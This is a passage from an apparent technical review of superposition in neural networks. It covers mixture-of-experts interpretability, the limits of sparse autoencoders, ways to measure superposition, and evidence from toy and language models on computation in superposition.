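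| 3.8 billion | 52.0% | 4.1 billion | 51.1% |

Monet had slightly more parameters and lost about one point or less at each size. However, it is a poor test of the argument about active neurons, because it computes all the halves and then multiplies the unselected ones by zero, which is more efficient on current hardware than skipping them.

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, started from the observation that a mixture-of-experts layer is mathematically one very wide layer in which most neurons are zero. If expert $j$ has activations $z_j$, output weights $W_j$ and routing weight $\omega_j$, the layer's output is

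$$\sum_j \omega_j W_j z_j = [W_1, W_2, \dots]\,\begin{bmatrix}\omega_1 z_1\\ \omega_2 z_2\\ \vdots\end{bmatrix}.$$

Ordinary mixture-of-experts models are only partly sparse, because nearly all the neurons inside a selected expert are active. Yang and colleagues therefore designed MoE-X with ReLU neurons and a router that favours the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. In a test with two experts running, the ReLUs reduced the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to about 166.

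They tested it on chess, where the board provides a known set of features. Coverage is the average accuracy of the best single neuron for each property of the board, and reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the board. All the models used the same number of parameters per input.

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
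| Monet, the two versions | 0.210 and 0.212 | 0.312 and 0.283 | 0.528 and 0.482 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The chess neurons in MoE-X were easier to read than those in the dense model, without a higher loss (though MoE-X started from the weights of a trained dense model, which may have helped). Most of the gain in coverage came from using experts at all. Monet scored below the dense model on both measures of readability, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its shared halves. They also found that widening an ordinary dense layer to 8,192 neurons raised coverage to 0.53. So width helps even without routing, and experts may matter mainly because they reduce the compute a wide layer needs.

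On one test set of ordinary text, the smaller MoE-X reached a perplexity of 19.4, against 22.8 for a dense GPT-2 (perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better). But MoE-X used 180 million parameters per token, and GPT-2 used 124 million. An ordinary expert model that also used 180 million is a fairer comparison, and it reached 18.4. At the larger size, with 555 million parameters per token, MoE-X did slightly better than the ordinary expert model, at 14.8 against 15.4. Making the experts easier to read therefore did not consistently worsen perplexity.

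### The experts still write to the same place

Features can also share dimensions outside the experts' neurons. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, each layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Two experts can write features to this stream in overlapping directions even if their neurons keep those features separate.

To study what the experts write, Mankash and colleagues compared a dense model, a standard expert model and their own design, in which each of the 768 experts can write to only one coordinate of the residual stream. The three used similar amounts of arithmetic per token. A language model then described what each coordinate of a layer's output responded to, and the researchers scored how specifically each description fitted new passages.

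| Model | Total parameters | Loss | Readability of output coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 104 million | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Standard experts | 364 million | 2.22 | 0.268 |
| One coordinate per expert | 274 million | 2.417 | 0.523 |

The standard expert model had by far the lowest loss and the least readable outputs. Restricting each expert to one coordinate made the outputs much more readable but eliminated about 85% of the standard model's improvement in loss over the dense model. Some of that reduction is due to having fewer parameters, and limiting each expert to one output number is a drastic restriction. A low readability score doesn't prove superposition, because rotated features would also score badly. Still, the result fits the idea that expert models benefit from letting many experts write to the same coordinates.

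Routing also doesn't reduce the computation added by widening the residual stream. Attention layers and routers process the whole stream for every token, so each new dimension adds computation in every layer. A model with a dedicated neuron for every feature might therefore still need superposition to pass those features from one layer to the next.

### Measurements in larger expert models

*The Expert Strikes Back* provides the main evidence for the prediction in full-sized language models. It covers 12 models and 58 concepts, including parts of speech, programming code and mathematical notation, and measures how well the best single neuron detects each concept. OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token, did better than a dense model from the same family that used all 7 billion. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts for each token, did worse than models with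 sparser routing.

These tests probably overstate the difference in superposition. They use only tokens that the router sent to the expert in question, so the router has already done part of the sorting. The concepts tested are also common, and in the toy models common features tend to get neurons of their own even when rarer features are in superposition. The researchers don't claim that experts are fully monosemantic, and they did not test the largest models.

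Ye and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion from six expert models with 7 to 106 billion parameters. They found that single experts handle unrelated concepts, and that only the sequence of experts a token visits over several layers has a consistent meaning. A colon, for example, takes different paths in a time of day and in a Python type annotation. But *The Expert Strikes Back* reports that one sentence can describe most experts well. The two studies may disagree partly because Ye and colleagues count which expert the router ranks first, while the other study looks at inputs on which an expert changes the residual stream most. Still, if meaning depends on the path, each expert helps represent many things, which is again a form of sharing.

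Some separation between experts does seem real. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) reports that in its image classifiers, experts became steadily more devoted to single classes as their number rose from 32 to 1,024. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) used sparse autoencoders with about a million learned features per layer. In every layer, more than half of these features were each dominated by exactly one expert, which varied between features. But one expert can hold many such features in superposition. Barez and colleagues also point out that methods like sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

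Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, came closest to counting features at equal compute. They trained a dense model and an expert model, each with five layers and the same number of active parameters, and fitted one sparse dictionary to both. The dictionary contained 18,940 shared features, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the expert model. The expert model thus had only about 10% fewer features. The count is also uncertain, because some of the supposedly shared features pointed in opposite directions in the two models.

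Shi and colleagues measure superposition by the number of features per dimension that a given type of decoder can recover to a set accuracy. None of these studies reports that number for a large language model, either inside the experts or in the residual stream. Frontier mixture-of-experts models may well have less superposition than equally capable dense models would, but nobody has shown that they are close to monosemantic.

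## The case that a superposition-free equivalent is not a well-defined target

To find out what a model would lose without superposition, we have to compare it with a second model, which Elhage and colleagues describe as a much larger network "representing the exact same features but with no interference". This comparison requires a definite list of features and a definite sense in which the two models are the same, and there are reasons to doubt that either exists.

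### What counts as a feature

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The broadest counts any function of the input, so cat and car are features, but so are cat + car, cat − car and infinitely many other combinations. A narrower definition counts only properties that people can understand. This would exclude, say, an unfamiliar chemical structure that the protein-folding model AlphaFold had learned to use. The definition they worked with counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably have a neuron dedicated to it.

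They called this last definition "slightly circular". For many purposes the circularity is harmless. For example, we can check that curves qualify as features because curve detectors appear as neurons in many capable vision models. But the circularity is a problem when we want to find out how wide a superposition-free model must be. We would have to count the features, and counting them by this definition requires looking at a very large model with one feature per neuron, which is the model whose width we wanted to know.

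Building very large networks and inspecting their neurons might not settle the question either. Some neurons might respond to a mix of properties at every network size, as Bricken and colleagues' argument about cross-entropy suggests, and those properties might then never qualify as features. Or each larger network might dedicate neurons to finer properties than the last, so the number of features would keep growing and no network would be "sufficiently large".

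Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as a set of inputs, so their definition doesn't need the larger network. Every neuron then has its own concept, the set of inputs that activate it. Whether the neuron is polysemantic depends on the vocabulary we compare that set with. A neuron that fires for tigers and cars looks polysemantic because we have no single word for the combination.

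Their framework also shows that some concepts can't have a neuron of their own in a given layer, however wide the layer is. A ReLU neuron fires on one side of a flat boundary. Zhang and colleagues prove that one neuron can pick out a concept only if the smallest convex region around its examples stays clear of the smallest convex region around all the other examples. Suppose a layer receives temperature as a single number, and the concepts are cold, warm and hot. No single threshold picks out warm, because it lies between the other two. It takes a pair of neurons, one that fires above 15 degrees and one that fires below 25. (A further layer could combine them into a neuron for warm.)

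The neuron that fires above 15 degrees also fires when it is hot. With the same weights, the neuron is polysemantic if the features are cold, warm and hot, and monosemantic if "at least warm" is one of the features.

### One layer, many dictionaries

Researchers usually estimate a model's features with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder has units called latents, each standing for one candidate feature, and the latents' directions together form a dictionary. Whoever trains the autoencoder chooses the number of latents, and so the size of the dictionary. If a layer had a definite list of features, one would hope that larger dictionaries would converge on it.

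One obstacle is feature splitting, in which several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace a broad latent in a smaller one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found separate latents for words starting with a small "l" and words starting with a capital "L", though one latent for both would have been just as reasonable. Splitting can also happen when the data has no finer features to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and others in which the data came from two clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents did better on the autoencoder's training objective than the best dictionary with two latents.

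Another obstacle is absorption, which occurs when one feature implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so a dictionary with separate latents for "starts with S" and "short" needs both for that word. Because training penalizes active latents, it can lower the loss by building the S direction into the "short" latent and switching the S latent off for that word.

Absorption lowers the average penalty. Suppose 25% of inputs start with S and 5% are the word "short", and both features have strength 1 and orthogonal directions. With one latent per feature, the average penalty is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. After absorption, the S latent is active on only 20% of inputs, so the penalty is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. If the autoencoder has to keep its directions at length 1, the "short" latent needs a strength of $\sqrt2$, which makes the penalty about 0.27. The reconstruction is perfect in every case.

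Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four latents on four known features, at right angles to each other in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, it recovered all four. When one feature appeared only together with another, it absorbed. So the standard tool can return the wrong list even for a layer with no superposition at all. Every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had released, showed some absorption. Changing the size or the sparsity did not cure it. (These tests cover only the spelling of first letters, and Shi and colleagues note that the measured rates depend on thresholds set by hand.)

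In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders converge on a canonical list of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into others). They trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents.

The small dictionaries were missing information. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding latents of this kind to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions. Reconstruction error fell with every doubling in size, by 18% at the first doubling and 6% at the last, so no size stands out as the one at which the dictionary is complete.

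The large dictionaries contained directions that could be broken down further. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder to express each of the 49,152 directions in a large dictionary as a sum of a few directions from a list of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy and Germany, among others. They argue that the sparsity penalty encourages combining concepts this way, because one active latent then replaces several.

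The number of neurons a layer needs to avoid superposition depends on which features it represents, as an example from Elhage and colleagues shows. Four shapes in four colours make 16 coloured shapes. A layer could represent them with 16 neurons, one for each combination, or with eight, one for each shape and one for each colour. Both layers distinguish the same 16 items without superposition, but the first is twice as wide as the second.

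Still, Leask and colleagues' second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. Shi and colleagues point out that it also used only the dictionary's weights, so it can't show whether GPT-2 itself uses the parts. Dictionaries of the same size are fairly consistent, with 94% of the latents in one dictionary of 3,072 having a close match in another trained from a different random start. Better training also helps. Shi and colleagues report that a variant called the Matryoshka autoencoder cut absorption of first letters in Gemma 2 2B from 0.49 to 0.05.

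Much of the trouble may therefore come from the method. Because it gets four known features wrong, we can't use it to show that language models have no definite list of features, but we can't use it to find such a list either. Whoever trains a dictionary also chooses its size. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for example, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) fitted dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents to the same layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

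### Days of the week on a circle

Some ambiguity would remain even with a better instrument, because models represent some things in ways that don't fit one direction with one strength. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle in a plane, and that the months also form a circle.

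Engels and colleagues call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation and shift of its axes splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might split into two independent features, but a position on a circle doesn't, because $x^2+y^2=1$ and so each coordinate nearly determines the other. Real activations meet such conditions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues score how close each candidate comes, and the cutoff is a matter of judgement.

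If a sparse autoencoder used two latents to represent the plane containing the circle of days of the week, both would have to be active for nearly every day. The sparsity penalty therefore favours many latents spread around the circle. The same activations can then count as one circular feature, two coordinates, or seven or more directions.

Newer evidence favours seven, at least in some respects. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activations of Llama 3.1 8B around the circle in equal steps. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Engels and colleagues had found that times of day shift the representation towards neighbouring days, which suggested a continuous scale. But Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted it by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases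 such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving along the circle also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, and ordinary web text formed seven clusters with empty gaps between them.

The circle may also depend on the layer's width. In Prieto and colleagues' toy autoencoders, the circle of month-like features disappeared once the layer was wide enough. If language models behave the same way, widening a layer to remove superposition would also remove the circle. But later layers may rely on it. When Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did arithmetic with days and months, replacing only the circular part of a layer's activations had most of the effect of replacing all of them. The wider model might have to do this arithmetic differently, and it would then be hard to call it the same model with the interference removed.

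### Equal in what respect

Even with an agreed list of features, we would still need to decide what the superposition-free model has to match. Average loss, the obvious candidate, is a poor measure of rare knowledge. If a fact matters on one token in a million, and forgetting it raises the loss on that token by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.000005. Forgetting 10,000 such facts raises it by 0.05, which a model could make up by predicting common words slightly better. Two models can therefore have the same average loss although one knows 10,000 fewer facts. Their benchmark scores would differ because of this only if the questions covered those facts. In the toy models, rare features are the most likely to be in superposition, so a superposition-free model would probably fall short on rare knowledge.

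Requiring the same output on every input is too strict, because the original model's outputs include its interference errors. For example, two features stored in opposite directions cancel when both are present, and a model without superposition would behave differently on those inputs. The differences could be large on inputs an attacker has chosen. Shi and colleagues describe toy experiments by Stevinson and others in which none of 1,000 attacks succeeded once the model had as many dimensions as classes. Most people would count that as an improvement, but if "equivalent" means "the same apart from the errors", someone has to decide which behaviours are errors.

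The most demanding standard is that both models use the same algorithm. Equal loss doesn't guarantee this, since Jermyn and colleagues' toy models had equal losses but very different neurons. Matching outputs doesn't guarantee it either. Shi and colleagues cite dictionaries that Braun and others trained only to preserve a language model's outputs. The latents differed between training runs, and the outputs came from different computations. This matters for the safety argument because if the superposition-free model matches the original only in loss, a complete list of its features tells us little about what the original computes.

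### Free of superposition in which part

A model can be free of superposition in one place and have a lot of it in another. Features with dedicated neurons may still overlap in the residual stream, and a feature may be spread over several attention heads or layers. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries fitted to several layers at once contain latents with substantial weight in most of those layers, which is consistent with superposition across layers but doesn't establish it. Even the weights can be shared, as Elhage and colleagues note in mentioning work by Cheung and others on storing several independent models in one set of parameters.

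In networks that process a sequence step by step, the count also depends on how long the network must store information. To repeat each of $d$ features after a delay of $\tau$ steps, the state must hold $d(\tau+1)$ values. For example, five features with a delay of three steps require 20 values.

Definitions of superposition differ even for a single layer. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer with feature directions $W$ has superposition if the matrix of dot products $W^\top W$ has no inverse, which is always true when there are more features than dimensions. Prieto and colleagues' two conditions, overlap and recovery, can hold even when there aren't more features than dimensions. For example, two features at 60 degrees to each other in a plane are in superposition by the second definition but not by the first.

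### Two measures that state their assumptions

Shi and colleagues offer a way to make such claims precise. They fix the list of features, how often each is active, the type of decoder and the permitted error, and only then measure superposition. If $f_i$ is the true value of feature $i$ and $\hat f_i$ is the decoder's reading, the recovery score is

$$R_i^2 = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f_i-\hat f_i)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f_i)}.$$

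A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and always guessing the feature's average scores 0.

The packing degree is the number of usable overlapping features per dimension. To find it, take the largest set $F$ in which every feature overlaps with at least one other and a single decoder of the stated type recovers every feature with a score of at least $1-\varepsilon$. In a layer with $m$ dimensions,

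$$\kappa_\varepsilon = \frac{|F|}{m}.$$

A value above 1 means the layer has more usable features than dimensions. A layer whose features are all at right angles to each other has a packing degree of 0, because none of them overlap.

The superposition benefit measures whether the overlap is worth having. It is

$$S = E_{\text{orthogonal}} - E,$$

where $E$ is the lowest expected squared error that the stated type of decoder can reach with the layer's code. $E_{\text{orthogonal}}$ is the lowest error it can reach with any code of the same width whose directions are all at right angles.

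Take two on/off features, each independently present with probability $p = 0.01$, that share one dimension as $h = f_1 - f_2$. A code without overlap can store only one of them. Its best guess for the other is the average, so its error is $p(1-p) = 0.0099$. For the shared dimension, a ReLU decoder with a bias can bring the total error down to

$$\frac{2p^2(1-p)^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2} \approx 0.0002.$$

A linear decoder recovers half the variance of each feature, and its total error is 0.0099, the same as that from storing one feature and dropping the other.

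| Decoder | Recovery score of each feature | Packing degree, 5% tolerance | Packing degree, 1% tolerance | Superposition benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU with a bias | 0.9899 | 2 | 0 | 0.0097 |

The same activations contain two usable features or none, depending on the decoder and the tolerance. With a 1% tolerance, the ReLU decoder scores about 0.0001 below the required 0.99.

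The choice of decoder can matter even more than this. If we allow any decoder, one dimension can hold any number of on/off features. We give them weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and read the total as a binary number. Only the precision of the activation limits how many features fit, so a 16-bit activation could hold at most 16.

Both measures take the list of features as given, so they can't be used to decide which list is right. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle and at most one is present at a time, always at strength 1. If we count the days as seven features, neighbouring directions have a dot product of about 0.62. A ReLU decoder that subtracts this amount from each reading and rescales can recover all seven exactly, so the packing degree is 7/2 = 3.5. If we instead count the plane's two coordinates as the features, their directions are at right angles and the packing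 degree is 0. A superposition-free layer would therefore need seven dimensions under the first list, but the existing layer is already superposition-free under the second.

### Which cost questions still have answers

In a toy model, the experimenter chooses the features and knows how often they occur, so the number of dimensions needed to remove superposition is well defined once we fix the permitted error. The two on/off features, for example, need two dimensions instead of one.

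We can define how wide a language model's layer would have to be to give every latent in a particular dictionary its own neuron, within a stated tolerance and with no loss of performance on a stated test. But that width depends on the dictionary as much as on the model, so it would be sensible to repeat the calculation with dictionaries of several sizes and see how much the result changes.

Researchers can also measure how a readability constraint affects performance without listing the model's features. They can train one model in the ordinary way and another under a constraint meant to make its neurons more readable, give both the same compute, and compare their losses. Readability is then a score on a fixed test, such as the one Yang and colleagues used for their expert models, which measures how well single neurons detect known properties of a chessboard. The difference in loss shows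 how much performance the constrained model gives up to reach its score. It doesn't show that superposition is gone, but someone who needs a readable model may care more about the lost performance.

Elhage and colleagues suggested that even a superposition-free model with poor performance would be useful, because its neurons could provide the missing list of features for ordinary models. The list would apply to an ordinary model only if both models had the same features. Researchers could test this by checking how many of the superposition-free model's features a simple decoder can recover from the ordinary model's activations, and whether changing those features changes the ordinary model's output as expected.

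## Whether trained networks really compute in superposition

How much larger a network would have to be without superposition depends on whether it uses superposition only to store features or also to compute them. Suppose 1,000 neurons compute 1,000 new features, which a narrower residual stream then stores along overlapping directions. A version without superposition would need a wider stream but no extra neurons. If the same 1,000 neurons compute 5,000 new features, a version without superposition would also need thousands more neurons. The theoretical constructions show that some weights can compute more features than there are neurons, but not that training finds such weights.

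### Fifty neurons and a hundred ReLUs

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, wanted a small network that performs more computations than it has neurons, to test a method that splits trained weights into separate mechanisms. Their network has 50 ReLU neurons and 100 sparse input features, and for each feature value $x_i$, between −1 and 1, it has to output $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. A fixed random matrix gives each feature a direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. The neurons read from the stream and add their results to it, and the transpose of the same matrix then converts the stream into the outputs.

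The stream already carries $x_i$, so the neurons only have to compute the 100 ReLUs. The naive solution assigns one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. When an ignored feature is active, its expected squared error is the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, which is 1/6. The average over all 100 features is therefore 1/12, or about 0.083.

The trained network had a lower loss than this, and each of its neurons worked on several features. But Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended on sparsity less than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

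Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual stream. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not quite perpendicular, and two of them typically overlap by about 0.03. Reading feature $i$ from the stream therefore returns $x_i$ plus a little of every other active feature, and the neurons can lower the loss by cancelling these extra amounts. In effect they are trained on the target

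$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx,$$

where $M$ contains the overlaps with their signs reversed. The second term is a linear mixture of the inputs and has nothing to do with computing ReLUs.

Bhagat and colleagues then trained a plain one-layer network on this target, which let them choose $M$. With the original overlaps, they reproduced the original results. With $M=0$, the network no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. As the typical size of $M$'s entries increased, the loss fell until that size reached about 0.03, then rose. A network trained with the mixing term and fine-tuned without it went straight back to the naive loss, so the term did more than help training find a better way to compute ReLUs.

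The noise $M$ in the target can lower the loss because it makes some directions stronger and others weaker. The weights into the trained neurons were mostly positive or zero. When one feature is active with a positive strength, a layer with such weights is a linear map from 100 inputs to 100 outputs that can preserve only 50 independent directions. Without $M$, every direction matters equally, so the layer loses half of the target. With $M$, the layer can keep the 50 strongest directions and lose less than half. For a random symmetric $M$, a rough calculation that ignores the restriction to positive weights puts the lowest loss at about 0.063, reached when the entries of $M$ have a typical size of 0.028. This size is close to the 0.03 in the experiments, and the trained neurons did concentrate on the top 50 or so directions of $M$.

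Shi and colleagues point out that these results come from single training runs without error bars. A hand-built solution based only on $M$ reproduced the shape of the results but had a higher loss than the trained network, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained. But the result at $M=0$ is hard to reconcile with this network computing 100 ReLUs in superposition.

### Why squared error favours dropping half the features

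Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. (Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.) Each feature was active on 2% of inputs, so each input had two active features on average. When trained on squared error, the network again computed the target for only half the features.

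When only one feature is active, sharing neurons can match the naive solution but provably can't beat it. Let $A$ be the 100 × 100 matrix whose column $j$ contains the outputs when feature $j$ alone is active at strength 1. The correct answer is the identity matrix $I$. Every column of $A$ is a linear readout of the same 50 neurons, so $A$ has rank at most 50. Any matrix of that rank differs from $I$ by a total squared error of at least 50, which is the naive solution's error.

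The proof relies on the linear readout. The absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues instead applies a ReLU to its outputs, which removes negative interference, and it shared neurons when trained with squared error. So squared error does not by itself rule out computation in superposition.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the linear readout and changed the loss to the average fourth power of the error. One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same total squared error, but their fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.01 respectively, so the new loss penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones.

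The network now handled all 100 features about equally well. To measure how unevenly the error was spread, the researchers took each feature's error in its own output and divided the standard deviation across features by the mean. The result was 0.999 under squared error, almost exactly what it would be if the network handled half the features perfectly and the other half not at all. For exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, it was between 0.028 and 0.046.

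These networks pay for the even spread with small errors in the outputs of inactive features. The one trained on fourth powers returns on average 0.81 of the correct value for an active feature, so the diagonal of $A$ adds up to 81. For a matrix of rank 50, this means that

$$\lVert I-A\rVert^2\;\ge\;100-2\cdot 81+\frac{81^2}{50}\;\approx\;69.$$

On inputs with one positive feature, this network's total squared error is at least 38% higher than the naive solution's 50, but its fourth-power loss over all inputs is about 28 times lower. Whether the shared code makes the network more capable depends on how harmful many small errors are.

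### Testing the code

In this code, each feature has strong positive weights (0.34 on average) to 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons and weak negative weights (−0.02 on average) to the rest. Each neuron receives strong weights from 10 to 12 features. Two features share about half a neuron on average, so an active feature interferes only slightly with any one other feature.

To test whether these sets of neurons identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that feature $i$ produces on its own neurons and placed them on the neurons of feature $j$. In every pair of features with sets of equal size, the network's largest output was then the one for $j$. The output therefore depends on which neurons are active, and hardly at all on their exact values.

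They also rebuilt the network from simpler parts. In one version, they replaced the trained readout with a scaled pseudoinverse, the standard substitute when a matrix has no exact inverse. Another version used only three numbers: one weight for a feature's own neurons, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the readout.

| Network | Fourth-power loss, relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
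| Trained network | 1.00 |
| Same input weights, pseudoinverse readout | 1.15 |
| Same sets of neurons, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed sets with small overlaps, three numbers | 1.12 |
| Random sets, three numbers | 1.90 |
| Half the features served, plus a constant guess for the rest | about 26 |
| Half the features served | about 28 |

The designed sets do as well as the learned ones, so it matters little which features share a neuron, as long as no two features share too many neurons.

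This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, but on a small scale. The network computes two features per neuron, and both the features and the function are artificial. A version with 1,000 features and 500 neurons also spread its error evenly, though the researchers didn't check whether it used the same kind of code.

### Other small networks

A loss closer to the one used to train language models can produce a similar code. In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (2026), Gibson trained a one-layer ReLU network to minimize the KL divergence, which differs from cross-entropy only by an amount the model can't change. The input is a weighted sum of a few tokens from a large vocabulary, and the network has to assign equal probability to those tokens and zero to all others.

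The network learned to assign each token a small set of neurons. The hidden layer roughly equalizes the values of all neurons that belong to any active token, and each token's score then measures how much of its set is on. The network makes a mistake when the active tokens' sets together cover the whole set of an absent token, which then receives about the same probability as the active ones. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for testing whether an item is in a list, fails in the same way. Small errors in other tokens' scores do little harm, because the conversion to probabilities gives almost no probability to a token whose score is well below the highest. Gibson's account of the trained weights is incomplete, and Gibson says there is no evidence that language models use this method.

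Trained networks don't always learn the encoding that theorists designed. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* reports that a network trained to compute every pairwise AND differs in key ways from the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues.

A network can also store more facts than it has neurons without any superposition, so the number of facts it stores doesn't show how many features it computes. *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* describes a six-neuron network that had to recognize the names of eight athletes and reject mixed-up pairs such as "Peyton Ruth". Some of its neurons each fired for several valid names and pushed the output toward "famous", as expected with superposition. Others worked in pairs and used subtraction. If "Babe" scores 1 and "Ruth" −1, and "Peyton" scores 2 and "Manning" −2, every valid name adds up to zero and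 every mixed-up one does not. Two neurons, computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-s)$ for the total score $s$, can then check any number of names, provided that no first or last name appears twice. These neurons compute a single feature, whether the score is zero, and later layers can't determine from it which athlete was named.

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked for shared computation directly in the weights. They trained small networks on Boolean formulas such as "$x_3$ and $x_6$, or $x_2$ and $x_4$". They hypothesized that networks learn the basic technique of Adler and Shavit's construction, in which both inputs of an AND have positive weights to the same set of neurons, which they call a feature channel.

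To find channels, the researchers looked only at whether each weight was positive, negative or near zero. The predicted patterns were much more common than in random matrices, and they emerged gradually during training. When the formulas became too long for the channels to fit in the layer, accuracy broke down, and the networks seemed to have no other method.

This approach identifies the mechanism directly from the weights, so it doesn't depend on a probe or a sparse autoencoder. The link between packing and accuracy also suggests that the networks rely on the channels, though moving activations from one channel to another would be stronger evidence. Most of these networks have one hidden layer and a single output, which only has to show whether any of the ANDs is true. They can therefore confuse one AND with another and still give the right output, which a language model often can't.

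### Compound words in Pythia

The best-known example in language models comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). The paper studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and looked for neurons that respond to 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors". A model receives each compound as two tokens, so to recognize "social security" it has to combine "the previous token is *social*" with "this token is *security*". This is an AND of the kind in the theoretical constructions. Compound words also suit superposition unusually well because two different ones can't end at the same position in a text, so the model never has to recognize two at once.

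Gurnee and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations, and restricted them to a few neurons. Many single neurons distinguished a two-word compound, such as "social security", almost perfectly from phrases that contained only one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. But the summed activations of three such neurons from one layer separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the sample, because the three rarely fired for the same unrelated phrases.

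As a check, they compared the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best of a set of random mixtures of neurons. The neurons predicted the compounds better than the mixtures did, so the features are not simply rotated at random. The early layers also combined large input weights with strongly negative biases, as expected of neurons that have to filter out interference.

The paper's own standard for conclusive evidence of superposition is identifying more features than neurons. The study covers 21 compounds, while a layer of the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters has 8,192 neurons. Gurnee and colleagues instead argue from plausibility that internet text contains so many names and common phrases that a model must detect more of them than it has neurons. They note that GPT-3, which has about 5 million neurons, probably knows of more people than that. The argument is reasonable, but a model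 may recognize many names without computing a separate feature for each, as the subtraction trick shows.

The study also doesn't report how changing the activity of the three "social security" neurons affects a model's predictions, though it does report such tests for neurons that respond to a whole context. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the smallest model's loss on French text by 8%, and a similar test in the largest model raised it by 0.2%. But those neurons appear to be monosemantic, so the tests provide no evidence that models use features in superposition.

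### Readable without being used

The missing intervention matters because even a layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable if it is wide enough, as Hänni and colleagues proved.

"A and B" can be read from a layer of ReLU neurons that has no biases and whose weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution. The reading is the summed output of the neurons whose weights from A and B have the same sign, minus the summed output of those whose weights have opposite signs, divided by the total number of neurons. If only A, only B or some unrelated feature is on, the two sums cancel on average. If A and B are both on, their inputs to the opposite-sign neurons partly cancel, so those neurons respond more weakly and the reading is positive. With 10,000 neurons, the reading is about 0.23 when both are on and about 0 when only one is, with a random error of at most about 0.01.

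The same recipe works for any pair, so an untrained layer with 1,000 input features offers nearly 500,000 readable ANDs, although nothing uses them.

The problem is less serious for Gurnee and colleagues' probes, which needed only a few neurons, whereas the random readout has to average over thousands. A comparison with an untrained layer of the same size would show how much less serious it is. But to establish that a model relies on a computed feature, researchers have to change the feature and observe the expected change in what the model does next.

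### Indirect signs in language models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, intervened in language models to test a prediction of the theory. A network that computes in superposition over many layers has to remove interference while keeping the features. It should therefore react more strongly to a push along one feature's direction than to an equally large push along a mixture of two features' directions.

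They changed the residual stream at an early layer of six models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters, and measured how far the stream moved near the end. Small pushes had almost no effect. The researchers recorded how large a push had to be before the response passed a threshold, first along each of two directions and then along mixtures of them. If $u$ and $v$ are the two parts of a push, each divided by the size that is just enough on its own, the threshold lay close to a curve

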